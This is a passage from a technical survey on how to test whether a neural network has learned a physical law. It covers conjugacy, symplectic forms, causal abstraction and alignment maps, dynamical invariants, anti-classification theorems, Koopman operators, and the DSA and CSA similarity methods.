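Physicists do use some time-dependent coordinates. An observer on a moving train describes a pendulum by Q = q − vt, and hardly anyone would say the observer has the wrong law. The only parameter in this transformation is the train's velocity v, and the same formula works for every system the observer might watch. A test could allow a small family of moving frames like this one, provided the family is fixed before anyone looks at the network.

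### A network whose latent variables stand still

The Hamilton–Jacobi Network of Saltzis and Tefas is designed to learn a time-dependent map of this kind. Its encoder passes a position, a momentum and a time through ten layers. Each layer changes the momenta by the slope of a learned function of position and time, then changes the positions by the slope of a learned function of momentum and time. These steps preserve the symplectic form for any setting of the weights. The decoder is the exact inverse of the encoder. In training, the network encodes one observation and decodes it at other times on the same stretch of trajectory. Saltzis and Tefas prove that the prediction error on the training data is zero exactly when the latent variables stay constant along each stretch.

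They trained it three times each on a spring, a pendulum and the Hénon–Heiles system, a particle in a plane whose motion can be chaotic. To measure how much the latent variables changed over time, they translated each latent state back into the starting state it implied. On new trajectories at the training energies, this implied starting state typically varied by 2 to 3 percent of the distance the system moved for the spring, 4 to 7 percent for the pendulum and 9 to 14 percent for Hénon–Heiles. For an encoder that ignored time, the figure would have been 100 percent. At higher energies than in training, the variation rose to about 20 percent for the pendulum and 30 percent for Hénon–Heiles.

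These results support the theory, but comparing latent dynamics would not show which law each network had learned, because the ideal latent variables are constant in all three systems. The law is in how the encoder and decoder depend on time. Encoding a state at time 0 and decoding it at time t cancels Ψ₀ and gives the network's version of the flow φₜ, which is the map to compare with the pendulum.

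One of their measurements comes close to this comparison. They fitted a linear readout of the pendulum's phase at time 0, then changed the time they gave the encoder. The recovered phase advanced at about the right rate, with a typical error of 1.3 percent. But the true rate falls by 0.072 radians per unit time between the lowest and highest energy groups, while the recovered rate fell by only 0.007 to 0.016. A spring's rate does not change with energy, so in this respect the recovered motion was closer to a spring's than a pendulum's. The smaller drop might come from the linear readout instead of the network. Measuring the periods of the predicted swings directly would show which is responsible.

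The freedom to choose Ψ₀ also limits what one can conclude from the latent variables. A fixed canonical change of these variables leaves every prediction the same because its effects on the encoder and decoder cancel. This holds throughout training, not only for a perfect network. The training objective does not include energy, but polynomials of degree four or less in the latent variables explained at least 94 percent of the variance in energy in every run. Saltzis and Tefas have not found out why training leads to such convenient coordinates. They also constructed inconvenient coordinates that leave the predictions unchanged in exact arithmetic but multiply the error by 144 in single-precision arithmetic.

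### Choosing the symplectic form afterwards

A canonical transformation preserves area, so both spaces it connects need a rule for measuring area. Phase space has such a rule, but a layer of activations does not, because nothing designates one unit as a position and another as its momentum. If we may choose the layer's rule after finding the map, we can make every smooth conjugacy to a Hamiltonian system canonical.

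Let h be a smooth conjugacy from a Hamiltonian system z′ = Ω∇H to a network's latent dynamics, with Jacobian M at the state z. At the latent state w = h(z), measure areas with the matrix

Ω̃ = (M⁻¹)ᵀΩM⁻¹.

This rule maps a small parallelogram back into phase space and measures its area there, so MᵀΩ̃M = Ω and h preserves area by construction. The matrix Ω̃ is antisymmetric and invertible, as a symplectic form must be. In higher dimensions, a symplectic form must also be closed, which is a condition on how it varies from state to state. Smooth changes of coordinates preserve this property too.

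The latent motion is then Hamiltonian as well. If K is the energy written in latent coordinates, the chain rule gives

w′ = Mz′ = MΩMᵀ∇K.

This is the frictionless port-Hamiltonian form from the first section, with an antisymmetric matrix that may vary from state to state.

The canonical test therefore becomes equivalent to the smooth one. No single scale factor for area could make the earlier match between a pendulum and a cubic well canonical, but the transported form does so with a scale that varies. Near the centre, a pendulum orbit that encloses 1 percent of its region has the same period as a well orbit that encloses about 2 percent of its own. Area there therefore has about half weight in the transported form, balanced by more than full weight further out.

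With two latent variables, the symplectic form is, up to sign, a positive weight ρ on area, and the motion of one system cannot determine the right ρ. If the flow preserves area weighted by ρ, it also preserves area weighted by ρ·f(K) for any positive function f of the energy K, because K is constant along each orbit. The new weight multiplies small differences in action and in energy by the same factor f, so the period 2π dJ/dE stays the same. The motion therefore determines the periods but does not determine the actions, which the canonical test was supposed to check.

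A second system in the same latent coordinates can remove this freedom. Suppose a network models a rod that swings freely, and the same rod with a magnet below it. If two weights are both valid for both motions, their ratio is constant along the orbits of each. Where the two families of orbits cross, the ratio must be the same everywhere, so the form is fixed up to one constant factor. Video cannot determine this factor because it does not show the rod's mass. One could learn the form from the free rod, freeze it, and check whether the motion with the magnet is Hamiltonian under the same form. This check requires the network to use the same coordinates with and without the magnet, which training does not guarantee.

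Methods for learning a symplectic form already exist. One that Saltzis and Tefas mention, Neural Symplectic Form, learns the form from data for systems whose variables are not standard positions and momenta. For the reason above, a form that fits the data used to learn it shows little, so checking it on other data is essential.

The architecture can also build in the symplectic form. In the Hamilton–Jacobi Network, the latent variables come in pairs, and every layer preserves the standard form on those pairs. The encoder therefore passes the canonical test whatever it has learned, so passing is not evidence of learning. One can instead test whether the learned motion has the right energy at each action. The design also needs momenta as inputs, but most measurements supply velocities or raw images. A symplectic map also does not guarantee Hamiltonian dynamics. When He combined such a map with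 a model flow whose rotation rates did not meet his condition from the earlier section, the result failed a check of whether it preserved the symplectic form.

Ordinary geometric area in the space of activations cannot be part of what the network has learned about physics, because it depends on how the units are scaled. Doubling the activity of a ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, and halving its outgoing weights changes this area but not the network's output.

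### Maps that do the physics themselves

If we drop continuity and require only that h pair the states of two systems one to one, the systems are conjugate exactly when they have the same number of equilibria, of periodic orbits of each period, and of orbits that never repeat. We can construct h by pairing orbits of the same kind, choosing a starting state on each one, and matching the states that the two systems reach after equal times. The resulting map satisfies h(φₜ(x)) = ψₜ(h(x)) for every state x and time t.

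A damped spring has one equilibrium, and none of its other orbits repeat. The same is true of a spring with negative friction, whose swings grow without limit. Both systems have equally many of these orbits, so a bijection with no further conditions can match a spring that comes to rest with one that never does. It can also match systems of different dimensions, since a plane has as many points as a line.

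Requiring continuity rules out the match between the two springs, because a topological conjugacy preserves whether an equilibrium attracts nearby states. But a continuous map can still perform the computation that we want to attribute to the network. In the previous section's example, the network only stores a pendulum's starting state x₀ and counts the steps n, so the continuous semiconjugacy s(x₀, n) = fⁿ(x₀) has to simulate the pendulum.

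Language model researchers have met the same problem in causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from addition. An algorithm that adds 27 and 64 might store the fact that it has to carry a 1. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers replace the part of its hidden state that is supposed to hold this fact with the corresponding part from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change from 91 to 81. Researchers make the replacement after translating the hidden state into new coordinates with an invertible alignment map, which is usually linear.

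*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines an exact match between a network and an algorithm as one where intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening on the algorithm. This condition is a commuting square with interventions in place of time steps.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes that there are at most countably many inputs, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, that some state of each layer can produce each output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order. Roughly, because different inputs remain distinct, the map can identify the input from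 the hidden state and then compute the algorithm's variables from that input. After an intervention, the inverse map can return a hidden state that makes the rest of the network give the required answer.

They also trained such maps, using invertible networks. In one experiment, language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters had to name the recipient in a sentence about two people. The alignment maps reached 100 percent accuracy on untrained models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On a simpler task of comparing two pairs of objects, the maps reached over 80 percent on a small untrained network. Because these networks were untrained, the skill must have come from the maps.

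The maps had low accuracy when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. With another proposed algorithm for the comparison task, accuracy stayed near 50 percent, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to an alignment network that was too small. Their theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that one can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

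### The replies, and how to limit the map

Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that simple definitions of computation are trivial because a physical system can implement almost any program under a suitable mapping. They accept the result and keep the permissive definition because someone who knows the map can still control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts, which they think is enough for a minimal notion of implementation. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations, which requires the map to reflect how the network works.

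This is a reasonable division, and a claim that a network has learned a physical law clearly belongs on the explanatory side. A law should hold for states that nobody used to fit the map. Testing on new trajectories would catch a map that had memorised its data, much as the new names did. But it would not catch a map that contains the law, such as s(x₀, n) = fⁿ(x₀), which works for every starting state and number of steps because it simulates the pendulum correctly each time. Testing on new data is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and the map needs a separate limit on its complexity.

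The usual restriction is to allow only linear maps. For physics this is too strict, since it rejects the disguised spring from the first section, whose second coordinate is y + 4x². It is also too loose, since *Parasite Features* shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that separates the inputs by some feature and another that changes the output when the state is pushed along it. If the separation is clear enough, a linear map can make an intervention on the feature push the state along the second direction, even though the network never connects the two. In one language model, this made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

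The same happened with the carried 1 in a model that adds two-digit numbers. The researchers found a map that controlled the answers as the algorithm predicted, then deleted the two dimensions of activity the map used. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so it apparently did not need them, though the researchers caution that models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

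A conjugacy test can go wrong in a similar way. A network might contain a copy of the pendulum's state that evolves correctly but has no effect on its predictions, and a semiconjugacy onto this copy would pass the test. One can rule this out by deleting the copy and checking whether the predictions get worse. Setting the translated state to a new value and checking the response also helps, but it isn't enough by itself because parasite features pass that test.

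Another option is to limit how much the map may amplify. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a representation using linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. This prevents the map from turning very weak activity into a large signal. But the limit depends on the scale of the activations, which is partly arbitrary. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also prove that, under stricter conditions, even rotations can produce parasite features, although they do not amplify.

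An exact match also doesn't show where in a network a variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that if a network matches an algorithm exactly, so does any one-to-one redescription of the network. A redescription can spread a variable over every unit in a layer, so the variable has a definite location only if we limit which maps are allowed.

There is no general rule for how complex the map may be. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never settled the same dispute about probes. Proposals included measuring how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and plotting its accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that comparing accuracy with complexity could be useful for maps too. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer alignment map worked almost perfectly throughout training, while the accuracy of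 linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task. The simplest map that succeeds might therefore reveal something about training, even though the success of the eight-layer map does not.

For a physical law, long runs provide a further check. A map of fixed size can often simulate a few steps of a system but not thousands, so a network that relies on the map to compute the dynamics should eventually fail the test. This check is weak for a spring, because a short formula gives its state at any later time.

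The most direct control is to fit the same kind of map, with the same amount of data, to networks that should not match, such as an untrained network or, as a harder test, a network trained on a different law. If the procedure can match a pendulum to a network that has learned the dynamics of a spring, then matching the pendulum to a network trained on pendulum data is not evidence that this network learned the right law.

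## Comparing invariants and Koopman operators

Two equivalent systems must agree on every invariant of that equivalence, so a single disagreement rules out every possible coordinate map between them without a search. For example, if a network's version of the pendulum has four equilibria, no continuous change of coordinates can turn it into the real pendulum, which has two. Because the comparison doesn't use a map, there is also no risk that the map, rather than the network, supplies the physics.

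### Invariants and the relations they test

A mismatch in an invariant of a loose relation rules out that relation and every stricter one. For example, two systems with different numbers of equilibria are not orbit equivalent, so they are not topologically or smoothly conjugate either. Invariants that only a smooth conjugacy preserves can detect more kinds of error, but a mismatch in one of them does not rule out the looser relations.

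| Invariant | A mismatch rules out | How to measure it in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of equilibria and periodic orbits | orbit equivalence | solve for states that return to themselves |
| Periods | topological conjugacy | time the returns during a long run |
| Topological entropy | topological conjugacy | count distinguishable runs as they get longer |
| Lyapunov exponents | smooth conjugacy | follow small displacements along a long run |
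| Eigenvalues and Floquet multipliers | smooth conjugacy | differentiate the step at an equilibrium, or around a periodic orbit |

According to *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025), a common way to compare learned models is to run them and see where the trajectories end up, often by eye. This finds stable equilibria, but it would miss a pendulum's upright equilibrium, because almost every nearby trajectory moves away from it. With a trained network, one can instead start from many states z and adjust each one to minimize its distance from the next state g(z). If the distance reaches zero, z is an equilibrium. This requires full access to the system, which experimenters do not have for a brain, as Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues point out in *Beyond Geometry* (2023).

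The derivative of g at an equilibrium then gives the eigenvalues. If one step of the network covers a time Δt, an eigenvalue λ of the flow appears as e^(λΔt). For the half-metre rod and a step of 0.1 seconds, the eigenvalues should be about 1.72 and 0.58 at the upright position, and both should have absolute value 1 at the hanging position. If their absolute value there is 0.999 instead, small swings in the network's predictions lose about 1 percent of their amplitude per period.

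Measuring the period takes more care because a network moves in steps. The period of a swing is rarely a whole number of steps, so even a network that has learned the motion perfectly may never return exactly to an earlier state. Its states gradually fill a closed curve. The rotation number is the average fraction of a turn around this curve per step, and dividing the time step Δt by it gives the period.

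Topological entropy measures how fast the number of distinguishable motions grows with time. Suppose we observe states to a fixed precision and count the starting states we can tell apart by watching for n steps. If this number grows roughly like e^(sn), the entropy is the value of s in the limit of perfect precision. It is zero for a pendulum and ln 2 for the tent map and the logistic map, whose distinguishable orbits double in number at each step. For a map of an interval, we can calculate the entropy from the number of rising and falling pieces in the graph of the map applied n times, which is 2ⁿ for the tent map. There is no equally simple count in higher dimensions. A semiconjugacy between closed and bounded state spaces cannot increase entropy, so a network with less entropy than the system it is supposed to model cannot have a semiconjugacy onto that system.

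Lyapunov exponents are the average exponential rates at which small displacements grow or shrink along a trajectory. To estimate them, we multiply the derivatives of successive steps and regularly rescale the displacements so that they stay small and distinct. Lyapunov exponents contain less information than eigenvalues because they leave out rotation. The weakly damped spring from the second section has two exponents of −0.1, and so does a system that decays at the same rate without oscillating. The exponents are reliable invariants only if the coordinate map stretches displacements by a bounded amount. The map y = 1/x, which turned decay into growth, stretches them without bound and changes an exponent of −1 to 1.

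A network with more dimensions than the physical system has extra invariants. For example, the network that predicted a spring from three positions has a third eigenvalue, b, which belongs to motion off the invariant plane and so is not a mismatch. One therefore has to identify the eigenvalues that belong to motion along the invariant surface before comparing them with the physical system's.

### Why agreement proves little

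Consider a frictionless pendulum in units where its potential is 1 − cos q, and another system of unit mass with the potential

V(q) = 1 − cos q + 0.2 sin⁴q.

The pendulum and the other system each have one stable and one unstable equilibrium, with eigenvalues ±i and ±1 respectively. They need the same energy to go over the top, and both have zero entropy. But in the pendulum, a swing out to half a radian takes about 1.6 percent longer than a very small swing, while in the other system it takes about 4 percent less time. The other system therefore has swings with shorter periods than any of the pendulum's, which means the two are not even topologically conjugate.

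Adding the periods of a few swings to the list would rule out this wrong potential, but another could match those periods too and differ at the energies in between. Many different laws can fit a finite list of numbers unless we already know that the system belongs to a narrow family.

### Theorems against a complete list

Smale's programme, described earlier, was partly a search for a list of invariants that would settle whether two systems are topologically conjugate. Foreman and Gorodetski proved that no Borel procedure can produce such a list for smooth systems in general. The class of Borel procedures is very broad. It consists, roughly, of everything one can build from countably many elementary measurements by combining them and taking limits, even in infinitely many steps. Examples include counting the points of every period and calculating how fast those counts grow.

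They proved that on any space of two or more dimensions, no Borel procedure can assign numbers to the smooth invertible maps so that two maps get the same numbers exactly when they are topologically conjugate. The same holds for infinite sequences of numbers and for smooth conjugacy. In five or more dimensions, no Borel procedure can even decide whether two given maps are topologically conjugate. Peng (2025), in *An Anti-classification Theorem for Minimal Homeomorphisms on the Torus*, reports that Foreman and Gorodetski, and independently Vejnar, have since extended this second result to every dimension.

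One could label each system with a countable graph or group rather than a number, and count two labels as the same if they have the same structure. Peng (2025), in *Anti-classification Results for Conjugacy of Diffeomorphisms on Manifolds*, shows that this also fails in two or more dimensions.

The proof encodes an infinite sequence of numbers in a single map. In two dimensions, it places a row of ever smaller discs in a square, crowding towards one edge. The map rotates the middle of each disc by its own fraction of a turn, so a conjugacy between two such maps must send each disc's centre to the centre of the corresponding disc. The sequence sets the height of every second disc. The other discs have the same heights in all the maps, and these heights come arbitrarily close to every height in the range. Because the conjugacy must be continuous at the edge, two maps are conjugate exactly when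 the differences between their sequences shrink to zero. Set theorists already knew that countable structures cannot classify sequences up to this equivalence.

The problem also occurs in systems less contrived than these maps. *Anti-classification for flows on two-tori* (Goncharuk, 2025) compares flows on the surface of a doughnut by orbit equivalence, which ignores timing, and allows only coordinate maps that can be deformed continuously into the identity. There is still no complete Borel invariant, even for flows given by convergent power series. Smooth flows that are this hard to classify appear in typical families with seven adjustable constants, and they remain when such a family is changed slightly. Peng's paper on minimal homeomorphisms rules out classification by countable structures for continuous maps of the doughnut in which every orbit comes arbitrarily close to every point.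 Such maps have no equilibria or periodic orbits to compare.

This rules out a universal checklist for certifying that a network matches a law, because a network's learned step could be almost any smooth map, and training on a simple system does not guarantee that the network's dynamics are simple everywhere. We can still prove that two particular systems are different, or prove that they are equivalent by finding a coordinate map.

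### Where complete invariants exist

Complete invariants exist for many narrower classes. In the oldest example, Henri Poincaré proved that if a continuous invertible map of a circle has an orbit that comes arbitrarily close to every point, its rotation number determines it up to topological conjugacy. Goncharuk notes that flows in the plane have a combinatorial invariant for orbit equivalence, a diagram that records how the separatrices run.

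Foreman and Gorodetski list several more. Morse–Smale maps have only finitely many periodic orbits, counting equilibria, and all of them are hyperbolic. Every other state eventually leaves its neighbourhood for good, and the sets of states that approach or leave the periodic orbits cross transversally. On surfaces, these maps have explicit complete invariants. A pendulum with friction behaves similarly, because all its motion runs between equilibria or comes in from higher energies. Some chaotic systems are also easy to classify. If a smooth map of a torus uniformly stretches some directions and contracts the others, an integer matrix determines it up to topological conjugacy.

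The theorem of Berger and Wynne serves the same purpose for linear flows. For frictionless oscillations around a single centre, the curve of energy against action is a complete invariant for canonical equivalence. Measurements at a few energies can only sample this curve, but it still gives a practical test for a network that has learned to predict swings, provided there is independent evidence that the network's orbits are closed and its dynamics are Hamiltonian.

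### The Koopman operator

The Koopman operator offers a way to collect many invariants in one object. Instead of moving the state, it moves functions of the state. If u is a function that assigns a number to each state, then

(Kₜu)(x) = u(φₜ(x)).

Applying the Koopman operator Kₜ to a function u of the state gives the value that u will have after time t. The operator is linear even if the flow is not, because advancing the sum of two functions gives the sum of the advanced functions. However, it acts on an infinite-dimensional space.

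An eigenfunction of the Koopman operator is a function that only gets multiplied by a number as the system moves, so that u(φₜ(x)) = e^(λt)u(x). For a spring with frequency ω, x − iy is an eigenfunction with λ = iω, where y is again velocity divided by frequency. The product of two eigenfunctions is another eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue is the sum of theirs. The square of x − iy therefore has eigenvalue 2iω, and x² + y², which is proportional to the energy, has eigenvalue 0.

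Conjugate systems share these eigenvalues, as Bollt and colleagues show. Let h be a conjugacy from φ to ψ, and let v be an eigenfunction of the second system. Then

v(h(φₜ(x))) = v(ψₜ(h(x))) = e^(λt)v(h(x)),

so v∘h is an eigenfunction of the first system with the same eigenvalue. In the disguised spring, for example, the eigenfunction is a − i(b − 4a²), which still has the eigenvalue iω.

This is consistent with the second section, where decay at rate 1 and decay at rate 2 were topologically conjugate although their eigenvalues at rest differ. Koopman eigenvalues depend on which functions we allow. If we allow all continuous functions, |x|ᵃ has the eigenvalue −a under x′ = −x for every positive a, so every negative number is an eigenvalue. The same is true for y′ = −2y. If we allow only smooth functions, the eigenfunctions for x′ = −x are the powers 1, x, x² and so on, with eigenvalues 0,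 −1, −2 and so on, while y′ = −2y has only 0, −2, −4 and so on. Comparing these shorter lists tests smooth conjugacy.

For a frictionless pendulum, the Koopman eigenvalues contain almost no information. If an eigenfunction is nonzero on an orbit of period T, its eigenvalue must be an integer multiple of 2πi/T. The period varies continuously with amplitude, so no nonzero eigenvalue can fit a whole range of swings. The only continuous eigenfunctions on the swinging region are therefore constant on each orbit, with eigenvalue 0. The same is true of any other oscillator whose period changes steadily with amplitude, so eigenvalues alone cannot distinguish these systems. The information about frequency is in the continuous part of the operator's spectrum.

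### Rebuilding the coordinate map

Bollt and colleagues reverse the argument to find h. If u and v are corresponding eigenfunctions of the two systems, then u = v∘h, so h = v⁻¹∘u wherever v has an inverse.

One of their examples matches x′ = x² to y′ = y. The first system has the eigenfunction e^(−1/x) with eigenvalue 1, and the second has y, so the map is

h(x) = e^(−1/x).

The chain rule confirms this, since y′ = e^(−1/x)x′/x² = y. If x starts at 0.5, it reaches infinity at time 2, while y grows from 0.135 to 1. The map works separately for positive and negative x, but it leaves out the equilibrium at zero. It also matches the positive states only to values of y between 0 and 1. This is therefore the easy kind of match from the previous section, between regions without equilibria or recurrent motion.

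With d state variables, we need d pairs of eigenfunctions, and equal eigenvalues are not enough to pair them correctly. For example, in the system x₁′ = −x₁, x₂′ = −2x₂, both x₂ and x₁² have the eigenvalue −2. If we match the coordinates (y₁, y₂) of an identical system to (x₁, x₂), we recover the identity. If we match them to (x₁, x₁²), the resulting map does not depend on x₂ and has no inverse. If we match them to (x₁, x₂ + x₁²), we get a valid conjugacy other than the identity. Bollt and colleagues either assume that the correct pairs are known or restrict the allowed functions until each eigenvalue has only one eigenfunction. A map obtained this way still has to pass the commuting-square test.

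### Equivalent operators for different systems

Eigenvalues can leave out much of the information in a Koopman operator, so another test is to compare the whole operators. Two operators are unitarily equivalent if a change of basis that preserves the lengths of functions and the angles between them turns one into the other. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) uses a standard example from ergodic theory to show that systems can have unitarily equivalent operators without being conjugate.

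A state of the two-symbol shift is a sequence of 0s and 1s that is infinite in both directions, and each step shifts the sequence by one place. The three-symbol shift does the same with 0s, 1s and 2s. A sequence returns to itself after n steps exactly when it repeats a block of length n, so the first system has 2ⁿ such states and the second has 3ⁿ. A conjugacy would preserve these numbers, so the systems are not conjugate.

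Their Koopman operators are nevertheless unitarily equivalent. We can build every function of a sequence from the constant function and simple functions that depend on the symbols at a few positions. One step shifts those positions by one, so the simple functions form endless chains, and the operator moves each function to the next in its chain. Both systems have countably many chains, and pairing the chains of one with those of the other gives the change of basis. Godara and colleagues add a fixed two-valued label to each system, which doubles all the counts but doesn't affect the conclusion.

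The same thing happens with pendulums. If we measure the size of functions by area in phase space, the Koopman operators for the swings of a half-metre rod and a two-metre rod are unitarily equivalent, although the shortest period is 1.16 seconds for one rod and 2.32 seconds for the other. For each rod, functions that vary n times around each orbit have frequencies between zero and n times the frequency of small swings. Every frequency falls within this range for infinitely many n, so we can pair the two rods' functions frequency by frequency.

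A change of basis like this does not come from a map between states. Translating the states and then multiplying two functions of the state gives the same result as multiplying first, but a general change of basis does not preserve products. Foreman and Gorodetski give another reason to expect unitary equivalence and conjugacy to differ. They note that the spectral theorem provides complete invariants for unitary equivalence of a large class of operators, whereas conjugacy has no complete invariants. Comparing operators is easier partly because it tests for a weaker relation than conjugacy.

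### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

In 2023, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues turned the Koopman approach into a practical method for comparing networks, called Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA). It starts from recordings of each system and lines up every measurement with a number of earlier ones, as in Takens' theorem. It compresses these windows to r coordinates and uses least squares to find the r × r matrix A that best predicts the next set of coordinates from the present one. This matrix is a finite approximation to the Koopman operator. The distance between two systems is then

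d(A₁, A₂) = min ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖,

where C ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The matrix C appears twice because a rotation has to turn both the states and the arrows that show where they go next.

They tested DSA on 240 recurrent networks trained to remember the states of three switches. Such networks solve the task with eight stable equilibria, one for each combination of states, but arrange them differently in space. A method that compares only the shapes of these arrangements grouped the networks by architecture. DSA gave distances close to zero and did not separate the architectures. In another test, the DSA distance hardly changed when they bent a ring of states into a new shape, but it did change when they cut the ring open.

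These results are useful for sorting networks by how they work, but they involve large differences, such as that between a ring and a line, and a test of a physical law needs to detect smaller ones. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) also notes that the number of earlier measurements in each window needs tuning, because the linear approximation captures nonlinear dynamics only if the windows are long enough.

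### The critique of July 2026

Godara and colleagues argue that DSA tests for the wrong kind of match, partly because it allows too many transformations. Most rotations of the space of functions do not correspond to any map between states, so DSA can give a small distance between systems that are not conjugate, such as the two shifts.

Its other error is that it allows too little. A conjugacy produces a rotation only under special conditions, mainly when it preserves the measure used to compare functions. For example, suppose a system multiplies its two coordinates by 0.5 and 0.8 at each step. In the sheared coordinates (x₁ + x₂, x₂), the same system has the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0, 0.8). The formula above gives a distance of about 0.23 between these two descriptions, but only 0.2 between the original system and one that decays at a different rate, multiplying its coordinates by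 0.5 and 0.6. The full method rescales its coordinates before fitting A, which can undo a shear if the recordings correspond and the compression discards nothing, but generally cannot undo a nonlinear change of coordinates.

Their replacement, Conjugacy-based Similarity Analysis (CSA), starts from a family of candidate maps h_θ between states. Let Φ(x) be a list of functions of the first system's state and Ψ(y) a list for the second, and let F and G be the matrices that approximately advance them. For each candidate, CSA uses least squares to find the matrix P_θ that best satisfies Ψ(h_θ(x)) = P_θΦ(x). If h_θ is a conjugacy, stepping and then translating gives P_θF, and translating and then stepping gives GP_θ. The distance is the smallest mismatch between them over the family,

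d(F, G) = min ‖P_θF − GP_θ‖ / ‖P_θ‖.

This is the same commuting square, written for functions of the state. P_θ always comes from a map between states, whereas the matrix C in DSA may not.

Godara and colleagues tested DSA and CSA on ten logistic maps, x → kx(1 − x), with k between 2 and 4. They calculated the distance between every pair of maps, then changed the coordinates of one map in each pair by h(x) = x + θ sin πx and calculated the distances again. A method that ignores coordinates should give the same pattern of distances both times. As θ rose to 0.3, the correlation between the old and new distances fell below 0.5 for DSA but stayed close to 1 for CSA, which also recovered θ approximately.

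A second test left the states unchanged but described one member of each pair with sines and cosines and the other with polynomials. The correlation with the original distances was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA, and the relative errors were 0.212 and 0.741. DSA's failure here is more worrying, because only the functions used to describe the systems had changed.

The third test used recordings and delay windows, as DSA normally does. Each system moved a number towards 1/2, multiplying its distance from 1/2 by 0.5 or 0.8 at each step. Godara and colleagues compared each system with a copy of itself in wavy coordinates, so the correct distance between them is zero. CSA never gave more than about 0.08, while DSA, adjusted for matrix size, rose to between 0.5 and 0.8 once the waves were strong enough.

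In all these experiments, CSA received a family of candidate maps that contained the true one. Godara and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that they wanted to isolate the mathematical problem. But for a trained network, nobody knows the right family, and finding the map is most of the task. If the family doesn't contain the true map, CSA can give a large distance between conjugate systems, just as DSA does. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against DSA as a test of conjugacy, but much weaker evidence that CSA is a finished method.

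The third test also averages only over pairs that should match, so a method that always gave a distance near zero would have passed it. The logistic experiments are better evidence that CSA can tell systems apart. Godara and colleagues describe their target as topological conjugacy, but the candidate maps in their experiments are smooth, so CSA tests for smooth conjugacy in those experiments. This is a stricter condition, since the contractions by factors of 0.5 and 0.8 are topologically conjugate but not smoothly conjugate.

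### What the other variants can establish

Some later methods improve how DSA works without changing what it compares. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) introduces fastDSA, which chooses the size of the matrices automatically and searches for the best rotation more efficiently. It was about 15 times faster than DSA in the paper's main tests, but it still searches for a match close to a rotation, so both of Godara and colleagues' objections apply to it.

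Behrad and colleagues also show that fastDSA separates two nonlinear systems with the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors, which a method that compares only eigenvalues struggled to do. Whether this is an advantage depends on the purpose. A linear change of coordinates can turn the eigenvectors of a linear system with distinct eigenvalues into any other linearly independent set, so different eigenvectors alone are not evidence of a different law.

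In *KoopSTD*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) focus on estimating the spectrum accurately by separating fast from slow behaviour and filtering out eigenvalues that the data do not support. They applied the method to physical simulations, brain recordings and language models, and found that larger language models tended to have more stable internal dynamics. A reliable difference between spectra could refute a smooth conjugacy, but matching spectra would leave open all the possibilities described above, including two frictionless pendulums of different lengths. *A Spectral-Grassmann Wasserstein metric for operator representations of dynamical systems* compares eigenvalues together with their subspaces. Its finite-sample guarantees cover how accurately one can estimate the distance, not whether a small distance implies conjugacy.

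Networks that receive measurements while they run present another difficulty, because DSA mixes their own dynamics with the effect of the input. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *InputDSA*, separate the two by fitting

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ,

where u is the input. They then collect the effects of an input after successive steps in the matrix K = (B, AB, A²B, …) and look for the rotation C that minimises ‖CK₁ − K₂‖². In simulations with 20 variables, of which they observed only two, they scored how clearly each method grouped systems with the same internal dynamics, where 1 is perfect. InputDSA scored 0.94 and DSA 0.6. When they grouped the systems by the effect of their inputs instead, InputDSA scored 0.83.

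The internal matrix A may be the wrong thing to compare when testing a learned law. If a linear network with state x predicts Gx and receives its own predictions as input, its state is updated by the matrix A + BG, where B is the input matrix. Two networks could have very different matrices A and still have the same A + BG. InputDSA can show that two networks process their inputs in similar ways, but a test of the pendulum's law has to use A + BG.

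In *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023) apply Koopman eigenvalues to a different system, in which the state is the network's weights and each step is a training update. They compare two sets of eigenvalues by measuring how far one would have to move to match the other. To check whether this distance is larger than chance would produce, they shuffle the eigenvalues between the two sets. For two optimisation methods that other researchers had proved equivalent by a nonlinear change of variables, 25 percent of shuffles gave a distance at least as large as the original, so the eigenvalues did not differ significantly. When either method was compared with a third, unrelated one, no shuffle gave a distance as large as the original.

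They also found that eigenvalues from the first 100 training steps differed between transformers that later showed grokking and transformers that did not. Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and succeeding on new data. They conclude that training is not conjugate for small networks with 5 and 40 hidden units. But 55 percent of shuffles in this comparison gave a distance at least as large as the real one, so this control does not support the conclusion. Another statistical test did find a difference.

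Redman and colleagues treat equal eigenvalues as equivalent to topological conjugacy for systems that approach a stable equilibrium. This criterion is too strict, because systems that decay at different rates can still be topologically conjugate. Their comparison fits smooth conjugacy better, and they restrict it to systems without a continuous spectrum. They also compare how networks learn. Two networks could have conjugate training dynamics and learn different physical laws, or learn the same law through training dynamics that are not conjugate.

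## Approximate conjugacy and tests on finite data

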